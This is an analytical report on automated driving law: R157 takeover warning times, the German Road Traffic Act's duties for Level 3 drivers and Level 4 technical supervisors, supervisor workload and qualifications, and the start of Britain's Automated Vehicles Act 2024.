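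One objection is that the number may be wrong. Ten seconds is generous for taking hold of the wheel but short for checking the mirror and the speed. Once a number is in the law, companies may design to it and stop asking whether it is enough. Amending a UN regulation also takes years, and the evidence may change in that time.

A minimum wait can also be too long. If a camera shows that the driver has collapsed, R157 still makes the car wait ten seconds after the demand before an ordinary fallback stop, although it may slow down in the meantime. A manufacturer with a reliable way to recognise collapse could argue for stopping sooner. But a false alarm would then stop the car on a motorway while its driver was able to take over.

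### The case for a justified time

A takeover time justified in a safety case can vary with the circumstances. For an exit several kilometres ahead, the car can give a minute's notice so that the driver has time to finish what they are doing. It can warn earlier in dense traffic, where Gold and colleagues found that takeovers were slower and worse. It can also treat a driver who is holding a phone differently from one who is already looking at the road. R157 permits all of this above its minimum but explicitly requires little of it. A manufacturer that left out these adjustments would have to explain why in a good safety case.

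Requiring manufacturers to justify the takeover time they choose also makes them consider the warning sound, seat position, fallback stop and driver's state together, since a weakness in any one can make the time too short. If the rule only set a fixed time, such as ten seconds, a manufacturer could comply without examining the rest of the handover.

Some administrators prefer performance-based rules for automated driving in general. When the US road safety regulator asked for comments on the draft global regulation, the American Association of Motor Vehicle Administrators (AAMVA, 2026) supported its focus on performance-based requirements over prescriptive ones. Such rules can also cover vehicles designed after the rules were written, which is useful for a regulation that extends from motorway pilots to cars without a steering wheel.

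Its weakness is that a manufacturer needs data on each combination of situation and kind of driver for which it justifies a time. Splitting 300 participants among four traffic conditions and three levels of alertness leaves 25 in each group. Even if all 25 in a group succeeded, the trial could not rule out a failure rate of about 11% in that group. The more precisely the manufacturer adapts the time, the less evidence it has for each adaptation, unless it can collect data on the road. The monitoring that R185 requires after sale would supply such data, but only once customers were already relying on the system.

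Drivers also need to know what the law expects of them. Someone who has learned that the car waits at least ten seconds may be unprepared for a model that waits six. A countdown on the display would reduce the problem, but it might also encourage people to use every second.

### Combining the two

R157 already contains both kinds of rule, since the manufacturer must work out what "sufficient time" means and respect the ten-second minimum. The practical disagreement is therefore about whether the time the manufacturer works out should still be subject to a minimum. The proposed exemption from R157 would remove the minimum for systems approved under R185.

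The evidence favours keeping a minimum warning time. Few manufacturers are likely to have tested enough drivers to show that a short warning works for the slowest of them, and a minimum protects those drivers while more data are collected. A regulator could allow a shorter warning in defined situations, such as when a driver has plainly collapsed, if the manufacturer's safety case dealt with false alarms.

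It is harder to say whether the minimum should be higher than ten seconds. Fifteen seconds would give most distracted drivers in Vogelpohl and colleagues' study time to check the mirror and the speed display, but it would not help those who grab the wheel after two seconds. At 130 km/h, the system would also have to handle another 181 m of road after meeting something it was not designed for. If the driver was unconscious, the car would stop five seconds later.

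For that driver, help after the handover is more useful than a longer warning before it. R157 allows corrective steering to fade out gradually, but the October 2026 proposal would require a gradual transfer of control. Merat and colleagues' results suggest that this help might need to last half a minute or more. It would have to be weak enough that the driver did not mistake it for the car driving itself.

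## The driver's duty to take over in German law

R157 places its duties on the manufacturer, so it cannot penalise a driver who ignores a transition demand. In Germany, the driver's duty comes from the Road Traffic Act (Straßenverkehrsgesetz, StVG). Parliament added sections 1a and 1b, which took effect on 21 June 2017. According to a 2018 briefing for the Bundestag, Germany's parliament, Level 3 driving had been unlawful, or at least problematic, before the change.

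Section 1b lets the driver turn away from the traffic but requires them to take over without delay when the system issues a takeover request. They must also take over without delay when they recognise, or should recognise from obvious circumstances, that the conditions for using the system as intended no longer hold. The first duty fits R157's sequence well. The second is harder to apply, because a driver who is allowed to look away has to notice something the car has not signalled.

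### What the car must be able to do

Section 1a permits automated driving only if the driver uses the system as intended. The current text of the Act, the Bundesministerium der Justiz's *Straßenverkehrsgesetz* (1909), includes amendments up to May 2026. It requires a system that can do the following:

- control the car, including its lengthwise and sideways movement, once the driver has activated it
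- obey the traffic rules that apply to drivers
- let the driver override it or switch it off at any time
- recognise when the driver needs to take control
- warn the driver of this with a "sufficient time reserve" before handing over
- alert the driver to any use that conflicts with the manufacturer's system description.

The manufacturer must make a binding declaration in the system description that the car meets these requirements. The system must also comply with international rules that apply in Germany and describe that kind of system, or hold an exceptional approval under an older EU directive. For an ALKS, those rules are R157, which is more specific than the Act.

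| Subject | Road Traffic Act | R157 |
|---|---|---|
| Driver's control | The driver can override the system or switch it off | The driver can do both |
| Form of warning | Visible, audible, tactile or otherwise perceptible | Visible, and also audible, tactile or both |
| Time | A sufficient reserve | Sufficient time, and at least ten seconds before an ordinary fallback stop |
| Improper use | The system alerts the driver | The system cannot start unless its conditions hold |

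The Bundesrat, the chamber that represents Germany's federal states, wanted the Act itself to be stricter. Its comments of March 2017 appear in the Deutscher Bundestag's *Entwurf eines ... Gesetzes zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes* (2017), the parliamentary paper on the bill. The Bundesrat suggested that drivers should be able both to override the system and to switch it off. It also suggested that the system should have to give every form of warning together, because a distracted driver might miss a single signal. The Act still joins the options with "or" in both places. This makes little difference for an ALKS, but for a system approved under R185, the effect would depend on how strict that regulation is.

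The length of the warning was also disputed. vzbv's *Rechtssicher Fahren mit automatisierten Fahrzeugen* (2017), a position paper by the federation of German consumer organisations, objected that the bill did not define a timely warning. The Bundesrat proposed a minimum based on human reaction time, which it put at 1.5 to 2 seconds, plus a safety margin. The margin would have had to be large, because although two seconds may be enough for someone already watching the road, some of Vogelpohl and colleagues' distracted drivers needed six or seven just to reach the wheel and pedals. A more useful suggestion was that the system should hand over only once the driver had taken control, and R157 later adopted much the same principle.

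### Why the person who activates the system is still the driver

Under section 1a(4), anyone who activates an automated system and uses it to control the car counts as a driver, even while not steering. This ensures that the takeover duties bind a particular person. Otherwise, someone watching a film could argue that the car was driving itself and the rules for drivers no longer applied. The definition should also prevent someone who has drunk too much to drive from switching on the system and claiming to be a passenger.

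The Bundesrat objected that this definition would in effect always leave liability with the driver and did not account for the manufacturer's product liability. The objection is only partly right. A person can be the driver without being at fault, and someone who looked away as section 1b allows and then took over promptly has met that section's requirements. But German civil law presumes that the driver was at fault, so the driver may have to prove this.

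### What "without delay" means

The Act requires the driver to take over *unverzüglich*. The government's report on the 2017 rules, the Deutscher Bundestag's *Bericht über die Ergebnisse der Evaluation der Regelungen zum automatisierten Fahren* (2021), interprets this as "without culpable hesitation" and adds that each case needs its own assessment. The driver therefore has no fixed number of seconds in which to take over.

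Suppose two drivers each resume control six seconds after a transition demand. One used the time to close a laptop, put it on the passenger seat and find the pedals. The other finished a page of a novel first. Only the second driver clearly hesitated, although the recorded interval is the same.

R157's ten seconds do not entitle the driver to delay taking over. Someone who deliberately waits nine seconds may breach section 1b even though the car never begins to stop itself. A driver who misses the deadline is not always to blame, however. The government's report treats a failure to take over as the driver's responsibility, but someone who faints without warning has not culpably delayed.

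A driver can also be at fault before the system demands a takeover. Section 1b(1) requires the driver to remain *wahrnehmungsbereit* (ready to perceive) so that they can take over at any time. A driver who falls asleep breaches this requirement, however quickly they react on waking. A driver who wedges a large laptop between their body and the steering wheel may also breach it.

The duty to act without delay is better read as giving drivers time to understand the traffic before they take the wheel, though it could encourage them to grab it sooner. During a transition demand, the system is still driving, so a driver who spends two seconds checking the road and the mirror is preparing to take over and shouldn't count as hesitating. When the duty arises without a request, the driver has less time to prepare because the system may already be making a mistake.

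### What counts as obvious

The driver must take over without a request from the system if they recognise that the conditions for its intended use have ended, or should have recognised this from obvious circumstances. If a passenger points out that the car has entered roadworks, which the manual excludes from intended use, the driver knows and must take over even if the roadworks were not obvious. If nobody says anything and the driver is absorbed in a film, the duty applies only if the roadworks were obvious.

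Both cases depend on the intended use, which the Act does not define. According to the Bundesrat, the government's explanatory memorandum left the definition to the manufacturer's specifications of the traffic situations in which the system can operate. The Bundesrat thought it very questionable to let manufacturers define the intended use when liability depended on it. It also asked which of the manufacturer's statements a driver with no technical training could rely on.

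A simple case is a driver who uses a motorway system on a country road. *Autonomes Fahren* (2026), a paper by the Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages, parliament's research service, takes this example from the memorandum. Other limits are much harder to notice. BMW's system did not work below 3 °C, and a driver watching a film would not feel the outside temperature fall from 4 °C to 2 °C, so the limit may not be obvious on the road even if the manual states it clearly.

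The Bundesrat showed that the meaning of "obvious" changes with the amount of attention the law expects.

| How much the driver must monitor | What would then be obvious |
|---|---|
| The traffic and the car, all the time | The system misses a road sign and drives too fast |
| The traffic and the car, some of the time | Sudden snowfall |
| Neither | Every warning light in the car is flashing |

It complained that the bill did not specify which level applied. The Act as passed does not require constant monitoring, since the driver may turn away from the traffic and from controlling the car. But a driver who must remain ready to perceive probably has to notice more than flashing lights on the dashboard. The Act does not specify how often the driver should look up. A driver who looks up once a minute at 95 km/h, Drive Pilot's top speed in Germany, covers about 1.6 km between glances.

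A burst tyre is the easiest example, because even a driver looking at a screen will normally hear the bang or feel the car pull to one side. R157 treats a sudden loss of tyre pressure as a severe failure, so the car should react too, but the driver must take over even without a warning. Seizing the wheel in the first second may not be the safest response, but section 1b makes no exception for a driver who thinks the system is controlling the car better.

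A police signal may or may not be obvious. A driver who is reading should notice a siren directly behind the car, but will see an illuminated "follow" sign on a patrol car ahead only if they look up. The signal also may not end the intended use. It clearly does if the system description excludes police checks. If the description doesn't mention them, the driver could argue that the Act requires the system to obey the traffic rules, and that they expected it to respond.

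Sudden snowfall is even harder to judge. In daylight, a driver would probably notice it within a minute or so, because the view through the windows changes and the wipers start, but at night, with a bright film playing, they might not. Snow can also build up gradually, with no single moment when it becomes obvious. Photographs of a white road taken after a crash will make the danger look unmistakable, but a court will have to consider what the driver could have noticed before the crash.

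### How a driver who looks away can be expected to notice

According to the Bundesrat's summary of the memorandum and the design of section 1b, the government answered that automated driving would be lawful only once systems were mature enough. The driver would then be largely free from monitoring the road, the weather, visibility and traffic, and could rely on the system within the limits of section 1b. On this view, the duty to take over unprompted is a narrow safeguard. Section 1a already requires the system to recognise when it needs the driver, so the duty matters mainly when the system fails to do so. The word "obvious" limits the duty to signs that a driver who was not watching would still notice.

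This defence of the duty is reasonable for loud or sudden events but weaker for gradual or silent ones, where the law relies on the driver precisely because the car has given no warning. The reason appears in the government's own evaluation, which adopts a definition from an international group of researchers. Under that definition, a driver who is not monitoring the driving situation is "out of the loop", even if they are physically controlling the car. The evaluation adds that monitoring affects how people build and maintain awareness of a situation. Section 1b(1) allows a driver to be out of the loop, even though section 1b(2) relies on them noticing some things.

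The rule is also partly circular, because drivers must stay attentive enough to notice obvious circumstances, but what is obvious depends on how attentive they must be. Suppose a driver wearing noise-cancelling headphones does not hear other drivers' horns. If a court asked only what this driver could perceive, the headphones would reduce the driver's duty. It makes more sense to ask what a driver who had remained ready to perceive would have heard. On that approach, wearing the headphones may itself be a breach, but the court still has to decide how ready the driver had to be.

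The Bundesrat wanted the Act to give examples of obvious circumstances. It also asked the government to consider specifying what drivers may and may not do at each degree of automation. Section 1b contains neither. The Bundesrat had the better argument on examples. A complete list would soon go out of date, but a few non-exhaustive examples would not have, and drivers would have known whether snow counts. Its broader complaint, that the bill shifted the remaining risks onto drivers to a great extent, is also strongest here, since a driver can learn which circumstances count as obvious only after something has gone wrong.

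The Bundesrat identified a further gap before the bill became law. Suppose the driver happens to look up and sees a lorry drifting into the lane while the system does nothing. The car is on a dry motorway at a permitted speed, so the conditions for intended use still hold, and the system has not prompted the driver to take over. Neither case in section 1b(2) clearly applies. The Bundesrat asked the government to consider adding a duty to take over when this is necessary to avert an immediate danger, but the section still lists only two cases. Since the person is still the driver, their general duty not to endanger others, which is not stated in section 1b, probably requires them to act anyway.

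### Films, books and phones

Section 1b does not list permitted activities. Watching a film on the central display should be lawful if the driver can still notice and respond as the section requires. Reading a paperback seems permissible on the same condition. Sleeping is not lawful, because the driver must be able to take over at any time.

Phones raise a separate problem because section 23(1a) of the Road Traffic Code, which sets out Germany's detailed rules for road users, restricts their use by anyone driving a vehicle. Under the text reproduced by the legal publisher Haufe, drivers may use an electronic device for communication, information or organisation only if they do not pick it up or hold it. They must also either use only voice control and a read-aloud function, or look at the device only briefly, as traffic and weather conditions allow.

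Someone using an ALKS is a driver under section 1a(4), so the Code's rule on devices, on its wording, still applies to them. Its requirement to look only briefly conflicts with section 1b's permission to turn away from traffic. The permission should prevail, because it comes from an Act of parliament and the Code is only a regulation. But the ban on holding a device does not conflict with section 1b in the same way, since a driver can look away from the road without holding anything. On a cautious reading, a driver may therefore watch a phone in a cradle but should not pick it up.

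In 2017 the Bundesrat asked for clarification on whether using a phone during automated driving would remain a regulatory offence. Section 1b still does not mention phones. The Code's rule covers a hand-held e-reader but not a paperback, which is odd in practice because the driver has to put either down before taking the wheel. Zhang and colleagues found that drivers who had been holding a device took over more slowly, which gives the ban some support. However, a ban based on that finding alone would be hard to limit to electronic devices.

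### When a late takeover is an offence

Sections 1a and 1b set no penalties of their own. If a late takeover injures or kills someone, the driver may be guilty of negligent bodily harm or negligent homicide under the Criminal Code. If it only endangers or obstructs other road users, it may be a regulatory offence under the Road Traffic Code. Such offences usually lead to a fine.

Section 1b helps to determine whether the driver was negligent. According to the government's evaluation, the 2017 law set out when a driver may turn away from driving without being accused of negligence. A driver who stays within those limits therefore has a good defence, but ignoring a transition demand breaches a specific duty.

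A driver can be convicted of negligent injury only if the delay also caused the harm. Suppose a driver keeps reading after a takeover demand, the car stops in its lane and a motorcyclist runs into it. The driver's delay could be a cause of the injury even though the automated system controlled where the car stopped. The case against the driver would be much weaker if someone who took over promptly could not have avoided the collision either.

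### The evaluation of the 2017 rules

Section 1c required the transport ministry to carry out a scientific evaluation of the new rules after the end of 2019. When the government reported to parliament in April 2021, Germany had not registered any cars with a system that met section 1a, so the permission to look away had not yet had any practical use. The government knew of no manufacturer that had applied for approval. It suggested that one reason was the lack of international technical rules before R157.

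The Bundesrat had asked for a broad evaluation, including the effects on consumers and insurance contracts, before automated cars came into wide use. The evaluation was done before then, but because there were no drivers to study, it could not establish whether people understood the duty to take over unprompted or how often they missed an obvious sign. It relied on research projects and the work on international rules. One project estimated by simulation that a traffic-jam system could prevent 8% of motorway accidents if every car had one. This estimate supports allowing such systems but is little evidence of whether section 1b works.

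According to the report, Japan and Germany led the work on R157's minimum requirements, partly with section 1a in mind. The takeover procedure was based mainly on contributions from BASt, the German road research institute. This probably explains why the Act's "sufficient time reserve" resembles R157's "sufficient time".

There is still little evidence about drivers. According to the Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages, the German authorities had approved two Level 3 systems by April 2026, but the number of cars fitted with them was not public. Both systems were optional extras, so registration figures for the models that offered them do not show how many drivers had the duty to take over.

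### The 2026 amendment

Germany has since amended both sections without changing the duties. The government's bill, the Deutscher Bundestag's *Entwurf eines Fünften Gesetzes zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und anderer straßenverkehrsrechtlicher Vorschriften* (2026), replaced "highly or fully automated" with "automated". The old terms had come to conflict with SAE's scale, because "high" automation means Level 4 on that scale and the systems defined in section 1a correspond to Level 3. Parliament passed the bill with changes on 26 March 2026, according to the Bundesrat's *Fünftes Gesetz zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und anderer straßenverkehrsrechtlicher Vorschriften* (2026), and the consolidated Act now contains the new wording.

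The new terms make it easier to tell automated systems from assistance systems. But the bill's explanation of the driver's role omits the duty to take over unprompted. It describes drivers as free to turn to other activities if they remain attentive enough to take over when the system prompts them. The duty to take over unprompted remains in section 1b(2), which still gives no example of what counts as obvious.

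## Germany's 2021 law and the technical supervisor

Germany's 2021 Act on Autonomous Driving added sections 1d to 1l to the Road Traffic Act. Unlike section 1b, which relies on a driver who may have been watching a film a moment earlier, these sections let a vehicle drive with nobody at the wheel inside an operating area, a defined set of public roads approved for that vehicle. Germany already allowed tests of driverless vehicles, and the government's bill (Bundesregierung, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und des Pflichtversicherungsgesetzes*) was meant to bring them into regular service. Most of the detail is in an implementing ordinance (Bundesministerium der Justiz, *Autonome-Fahrzeuge-Genehmigungs-und-Betriebs-Verordnung*, 2022).

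The technical supervisor is a person outside the vehicle who can switch off its driving function or approve a manoeuvre, but does not normally drive.

### Stopping before asking

An ALKS that reaches one of its limits asks the driver to take over, and ordinarily stops only if the driver does not respond. A driverless vehicle has no driver to ask, so it must be able to stop by itself. The Act calls the result a minimal risk condition: the vehicle stands still in the safest possible place with its hazard lights on. Under section 1e, the vehicle must reach this condition when:

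- it could continue only by breaking traffic law
- it reaches a limit of the system or the edge of its operating area
- a technical fault impairs its ability to drive itself
- its radio link fails or someone gains unauthorised access to it
- the supervisor or a passenger deactivates the driving function
- the supervisor specifies a manoeuvre that would endanger people.

The government's bill gave only the technical supervisor the power to deactivate the system. Committee amendments published by the Deutscher Bundestag in May 2021 extended that power to passengers. A passenger who deactivates the system stops the vehicle but does not take control of it.

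After a defect, the ordinance limits the vehicle to walking pace, with its hazard lights on, while it looks for a place to stop. At 5 km/h, the vehicle would take 72 seconds to reach a lay-by 100 m away.

### How a stuck vehicle gets moving again

Suppose a driverless shuttle with two passengers comes up behind a broken-down van that blocks its lane. The shuttle can only get past by crossing an unbroken centre line, which the traffic rules forbid.

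1. The shuttle stops behind the van and switches on its hazard lights.
2. The supervisor contacts the passengers without delay and takes any steps needed to keep the traffic safe.
3. The shuttle proposes a manoeuvre, such as crossing the line and passing the van slowly, and sends data about the situation.
4. The supervisor assesses the proposal. They must release it if the data allow them to judge the situation and the manoeuvre would not endanger road safety. Otherwise the shuttle stays where it is.
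5. Before letting the shuttle leave the minimal risk condition, the supervisor must investigate what triggered the stop and whether it was necessary. They must also record the result.
6. The shuttle steers around the van by itself and remains responsible for avoiding a collision on the way.

Neither condition in step 4 requires the manoeuvre to comply with the ordinary traffic rules. Such a requirement would make little sense, since the shuttle stopped because it could not continue without breaking one. The supervisor's main contribution here seems to be judging when a rule should be set aside, which the Act does not leave to software.

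If another problem leaves the vehicle unable to work out a manoeuvre, section 1e(3) allows a design in which the supervisor specifies one. The vehicle must check the instruction before carrying it out. If a supervisor tells the shuttle to drive over the pavement and a child is standing there, the shuttle must not carry out the manoeuvre and must remain in, or return to, a minimal risk condition.

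This safeguard works only if the vehicle detects the child. Fischer (2025), of the German Aerospace Center, warned in a presentation on vehicle approval that recognising people reliably and distinguishing them from objects still takes great technical effort. Fischer was discussing the Act's rules on accident avoidance, but the check on the supervisor's instructions depends on the same ability.

### Deciding without driving

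The supervisor's task differs from the driver's at almost every point.

| | Driver under section 1b | Technical supervisor |
|---|---|---|
| Before the request | May look away but must stay ready to take over | Need not watch the vehicle continuously |
| What the vehicle is doing | Driving | Standing still, in the example above |
| What the human must do | Take control | Assess a manoeuvre and release it or refuse |
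| Who steers afterwards | The human | The vehicle |
| If the human does not respond | The car begins a fallback stop | The vehicle stays where it is |

A supervisor does not have to find the pedals or steady the steering, and can spend a minute studying the scene while the shuttle waits. This removes much of the difficulty that drivers had in the takeover experiments.

Unlike the driver, the supervisor also has no duty to notice obvious circumstances. Section 1f lists four duties, each triggered by a signal from the vehicle or by its entering a minimal risk condition. If the shuttle misreads a sign and drives on without detecting its error, none of the four requires the supervisor to notice. The Act relies instead on the vehicle to monitor itself, so vehicle approval matters more than at Level 3.

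The ordinance requires the supervisor to drive the vehicle manually only if a defect caused the stop, and then until someone has repaired the defect. The supervisor cannot do this from a distant control centre, so somebody has to travel to the vehicle. A hand-held remote control may work only within 6 m of the vehicle and at walking pace, and anything faster requires driving from a seat inside. If the vehicle is endangering traffic in the meantime, it must leave the road without delay, and the supervisor investigates afterwards using the stored data.

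A separate 2025 ordinance governs driving from a control centre. A person who steers a vehicle remotely under that ordinance is the vehicle's driver, but a technical supervisor who releases a manoeuvre is not.

### What the keeper, supervisor and manufacturer must do

The Act divides the work that would otherwise fall to a driver and an ordinary vehicle owner.

| Who | Main duties |
|---|---|
| Keeper | Maintain the vehicle, ensure compliance with traffic rules not addressed to drivers, and make sure that someone performs the supervisor's tasks |
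| Technical supervisor | Assess and release manoeuvres, deactivate the system when it signals the need, respond to its status signals, and contact passengers after a stop |
| Manufacturer | Assess the risks, prove that the vehicle is secure against attack and has a safe radio link, declare that it meets the Act's requirements, offer training, and report tampering |

The keeper must start each day's operation with a test drive, followed by checks of the brakes, steering, lights, tyres, chassis and sensors. A full inspection is due every 90 days and the official roadworthiness test every six months. Keepers may act as supervisor if they are qualified. Otherwise, they must appoint someone who is and provide suitable rooms and computer systems.

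These duties also affect who pays after a crash. The Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages explain that the law presumes a driver to be at fault, but not a supervisor.

### Approving the vehicle and the operating area

The manufacturer first applies to the KBA, the federal motor transport authority, for an operating permit. The application includes a safety concept, an operating manual and a catalogue of test scenarios. The KBA selects some of these scenarios for its own tests, which include drives in real traffic. The test cases must be able to show that the vehicle is safer than human-driven ones. Section 1e accepts an EU type approval in place of the German permit.

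The keeper then proposes an operating area. The authority responsible under state law decides whether to approve it, except on federal trunk roads run by the federal government, where a federal company decides. The authority must find that:

- the vehicle can handle the area by itself
- the roads meet the vehicle's technical requirements
- the service would not endanger people significantly more than normal local traffic does
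- no other public interest, such as pollution control, stands in the way.

The keeper must also prove that a supervisor can deactivate the vehicle and approve manoeuvres anywhere in the area at any time. A valley without mobile reception could therefore rule out a route the vehicle could otherwise drive. After these approvals, the keeper can register and insure the vehicle. One area approval can cover several identical vehicles, and the authority may initially forbid them to carry passengers or goods.

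Bitkom's *Rechtsrahmen für autonomes Fahren zukunftsfest gestalten* (2026), a position paper by Germany's digital industry association, proposes that a central body such as the KBA approve operating areas. It also proposes that authorities treat the transport ministry's 2024 assessment guide, now only a recommendation, as binding. A company expanding into several states would then face one interpretation of the rules. The present system draws on local knowledge because the authority must consult the municipality concerned. A binding guide would preserve this while removing some of the inconsistency, so it seems the better first step.

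### Vehicles that also have a driver's seat

EU law calls a driverless vehicle that also has ordinary controls a dual-mode vehicle. According to the Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages, the EU rules allow it to switch between manual and fully automated driving only while stationary. The person taking over can therefore get into the seat, look around and set off when ready, whereas under R157 the driver takes over a moving car.

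The German ordinance also prohibits reactivating the autonomous function of a vehicle with ordinary controls and an impaired system until the impairment is gone, though a person can still drive the vehicle away.

Private cars fit the Act less well. In its 2021 response to the draft, *Stellungnahme Gesetz zum autonomen Fahren*, the German carmakers' association VDA quoted the transport ministry as wanting to allow dual-mode cars that park themselves. The ministry gave section 1h as the legal basis. That section covers functions that a manufacturer has built into a car but that no applicable international rules yet describe. Such a function must stay off, without affecting the car's other systems, until the KBA gives special permission to activate it.

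VDA objected that the duties of keepers and supervisors had been written for shuttles and did not suit privately owned cars. The objection is convincing, because private owners are not going to do a test drive and check the chassis every morning, or appoint an engineer to supervise their car's parking. Section 1e leaves operation under section 1h "unaffected" by its own conditions, which suggests that such a car might not need an approved operating area. But section 1h does not specify which of the keeper's and supervisor's duties would still apply.

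### Permits, trials and the official evaluation

On 27 April 2026, nearly five years after parliament passed the Act, the KBA told the Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages that no vehicle in Germany had a Level 4 operating permit, so no regular driverless service was running under a German permit. Mercedes-Benz and Volkswagen were planning to launch robotaxis for business customers in Germany during 2026, using the S-Class and the ID. Buzz AD.

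In May 2026, the EU route also allowed only small series of up to 1,500 vehicles a year. According to the studies and companies that the research service reviewed, the largest obstacle was the lack of harmonised international rules, because manufacturers could not sell the same vehicle widely enough to recover its cost. On that view, changing the supervisor's job alone would not create a market.

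Many German cities have had Level 4 public transport trials under test permits, which normally last up to four years. The trials show how the vehicles handle traffic but reveal little about remote supervision. Section 1i requires a technical supervisor to be on site and to monitor a test vehicle permanently, whereas the Act requires neither in regular service.

Section 1l required the transport ministry to evaluate the Act after the end of 2023 and report to parliament, with a second evaluation by 2030 if necessary. It lists three subjects in particular: the effect on the development of autonomous driving, data protection, and the findings from test permits. It does not list whether one person can safely supervise a fleet. An early evaluation could hardly have answered that question with so little regular operation to study.

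### How many vehicles one person may supervise

Neither the Act nor the ordinance sets a maximum number of vehicles per supervisor. A driverless service saves little on staff if each vehicle needs its own supervisor, but a supervisor with too many vehicles will keep some of them waiting.

Waiting times can grow quickly as a supervisor takes on more vehicles. Suppose each vehicle needs help once every four hours and each request takes three minutes on average. With *N* vehicles, the supervisor is busy for a share *ρ* = 3*N*/240 of the time. If requests arrive at random and some take much longer than others, a standard queueing formula gives an average wait of 3*ρ*/(1 − *ρ*) minutes.

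| Vehicles per supervisor | Share of time busy | Average wait before the supervisor responds |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 25% | 1 minute |
| 40 | 50% | 3 minutes |
| 60 | 75% | 9 minutes |

The inputs are invented, but in general the wait grows faster than the fleet. Here, tripling the fleet from 20 to 60 vehicles makes the wait nine times as long. The formula assumes that vehicles get stuck independently. If sudden snow stopped 20 of them together, the last would wait 57 minutes.

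A fixed maximum number of vehicles per supervisor would be easy to enforce but hard to choose, because a shuttle on a quiet hospital campus may need far less help than a taxi in a city centre. The ordinance limits the number indirectly by requiring the keeper to show that the supervisor can act at all times, and the authority must revoke the approval if this is no longer so. The authority could also set a maximum for a particular service as a condition of approval. Setting limits case by case is sensible while experience is scarce, although authorities may choose different numbers for similar services.

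### The qualifications required

A supervisor must have a degree or a state technician's qualification in mechanical, vehicle, electrical or aerospace engineering. They also need training from the manufacturer and a driving licence for that class of vehicle. Having more than three penalty points on their driving record disqualifies them.

Bitkom's *Stellungnahme Autonome-Fahrzeuge-Genehmigungs-und-Betriebs-Verordnung (AFGBV) des BMDV* (2022) argued that such requirements made it harder to hire staff without making the service safer. The association wanted supervisors of large fleets to be able to share the work with people trained for particular tasks, who would not need a technical degree.

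The ordinance now allows much of this. With the keeper's consent, a supervisor may use helpers with at least three years' experience in transport or the motor trade. They must train with the manufacturer every year and pass a practical test that includes simulated breakdowns. Helpers with a suitable driving licence may release manoeuvres.

This weakens the case for requiring the supervisor to have a degree. Deciding whether a shuttle can safely pass a van mainly requires knowledge of traffic, and the ordinance already lets an experienced bus driver make that decision. An engineering qualification is more useful for investigating why the vehicle stopped or interpreting a fault signal.

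The Act requires the technical supervisor to be a natural person. Bitkom has since proposed allowing companies to fill the role so that fleets can grow more easily. A company could organise shifts and replace absent staff without changing who formally holds the role, and Britain's Act gives a comparable role to licensed operators. The risk is that no individual would feel responsible for approving a manoeuvre, but requiring the company to record which employee approved each one would largely address this.

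### Whether an uninvolved supervisor can judge in time

A supervisor may turn to the shuttle straight after dealing with a vehicle on the other side of town. They will not have seen how the situation developed, and will know only what the shuttle's sensors and cameras transmit. Participants in Lu, Coster and de Winter's experiment needed several seconds to take in an unfamiliar traffic scene, and a supervisor will probably need at least as long.

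For a stationary shuttle, that is usually acceptable. The supervisor can ask for more data or refuse, and the main drawback is delay. Traffic may change between the decision and the manoeuvre. A cyclist at 20 km/h covers 28 m in five seconds, for example, but the vehicle still has to watch for the cyclist and brake.

The supervisor has less time to respond if the vehicle is still moving when it requests a manoeuvre or signals that the supervisor should deactivate it. The Act requires a "sufficient time reserve" in both cases, the same phrase it uses for drivers at Level 3, and again does not specify a number of seconds. The vehicle's ability to stop by itself protects against a late response better than any fixed time would, provided it can find somewhere safe to stop.

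Hasty approval may be the greater danger. If the first 99 proposals in a shift are sound, a supervisor with several vehicles waiting may barely look at the hundredth before approving it. The keeper must store the vehicle's speed and the time of each approval, so an authority could find manoeuvres approved within two seconds of the vehicle stopping, but the Act does not require anyone to look for them.

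## The user-in-charge in British law

Britain's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* protects a person who switches on a Level 3 system from prosecution for the way the car drives itself. The protection normally lasts until they take control or the time to respond to a transition demand runs out. The relevant provisions are not yet in force, so no court has applied them. Under German law, the same person is still the driver and may have to take over without a prompt.

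### The self-driving test

Under section 1, a vehicle satisfies the self-driving test if it has a feature meant to let it travel autonomously and the feature can do this safely and legally. A vehicle travels autonomously when its own equipment controls it and nobody is monitoring the vehicle or its surroundings "with a view to immediate intervention". "Safely" means to an acceptably safe standard, and "legally" means with an acceptably low risk of committing a traffic infraction. The test applies to particular places and conditions, so a feature may pass on a dry motorway and fail on a country road. A system that relies on the driver to spot a stationary lorry fails everywhere, because the driver has to monitor the road.

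The test builds on a recommendation in *Automated Vehicles* (2022), the final report that the Scottish Law Commission and its counterpart for England and Wales published after four years of work. The Commissions argued that people either pay attention or they do not, so the law needs a clear line between systems that require attention and systems that don't. They also distinguished monitoring from being receptive to an alert. A user can respond to a transition demand without having watched the road, just as someone can hear a telephone ring without having monitored it.

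The Law Commissions noted that their test matched none of SAE's levels. A Level 3 design may rely on the person to notice an evident vehicle failure, such as a burst tyre, even if the system gives no warning. The British test does not allow this, so a Level 3 car whose safety depended on it could fail. The test does allow a manufacturer to rely on the person to answer a transition demand, which a Level 4 design cannot do.

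Passing the test is also separate from type approval. The Department for Transport's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024 Explanatory Notes* (2024) explain that a vehicle needs type approval before its keeper can register it, whereas authorisation determines whether legal responsibilities change. Without authorisation, the person in the driver's seat may use the feature only as driver assistance. A car with full R157 approval could be lawful to sell in Britain even though its driver would still have to watch the road.

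### Who answers for the driving

Every authorised vehicle must have an authorised self-driving entity, which is generally responsible for ensuring that the vehicle continues to satisfy the self-driving test. The carmaker, a software company or a joint venture between them could fill this role. The entity must be competent, of good repute and good financial standing. In its call for evidence, the Department for Transport explained that the entity needs enough money to update the software throughout the vehicle's life and to pay any penalties. A public register will name the entity for each authorisation.

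If a car runs a red light while driving itself, the regulator deals with the entity. The Act provides several powers.

| Measure | When the government can use it |
|---|---|
| Compliance notice, redress notice or fine | The entity breaks its regulatory requirements, or the car commits a traffic infraction or no longer passes the self-driving test |
| Change, suspension or withdrawal of the authorisation | The same grounds; the government may also suspend on suspicion while it investigates |
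| Criminal prosecution | The entity gives false safety information, withholds it or ignores a statutory notice |

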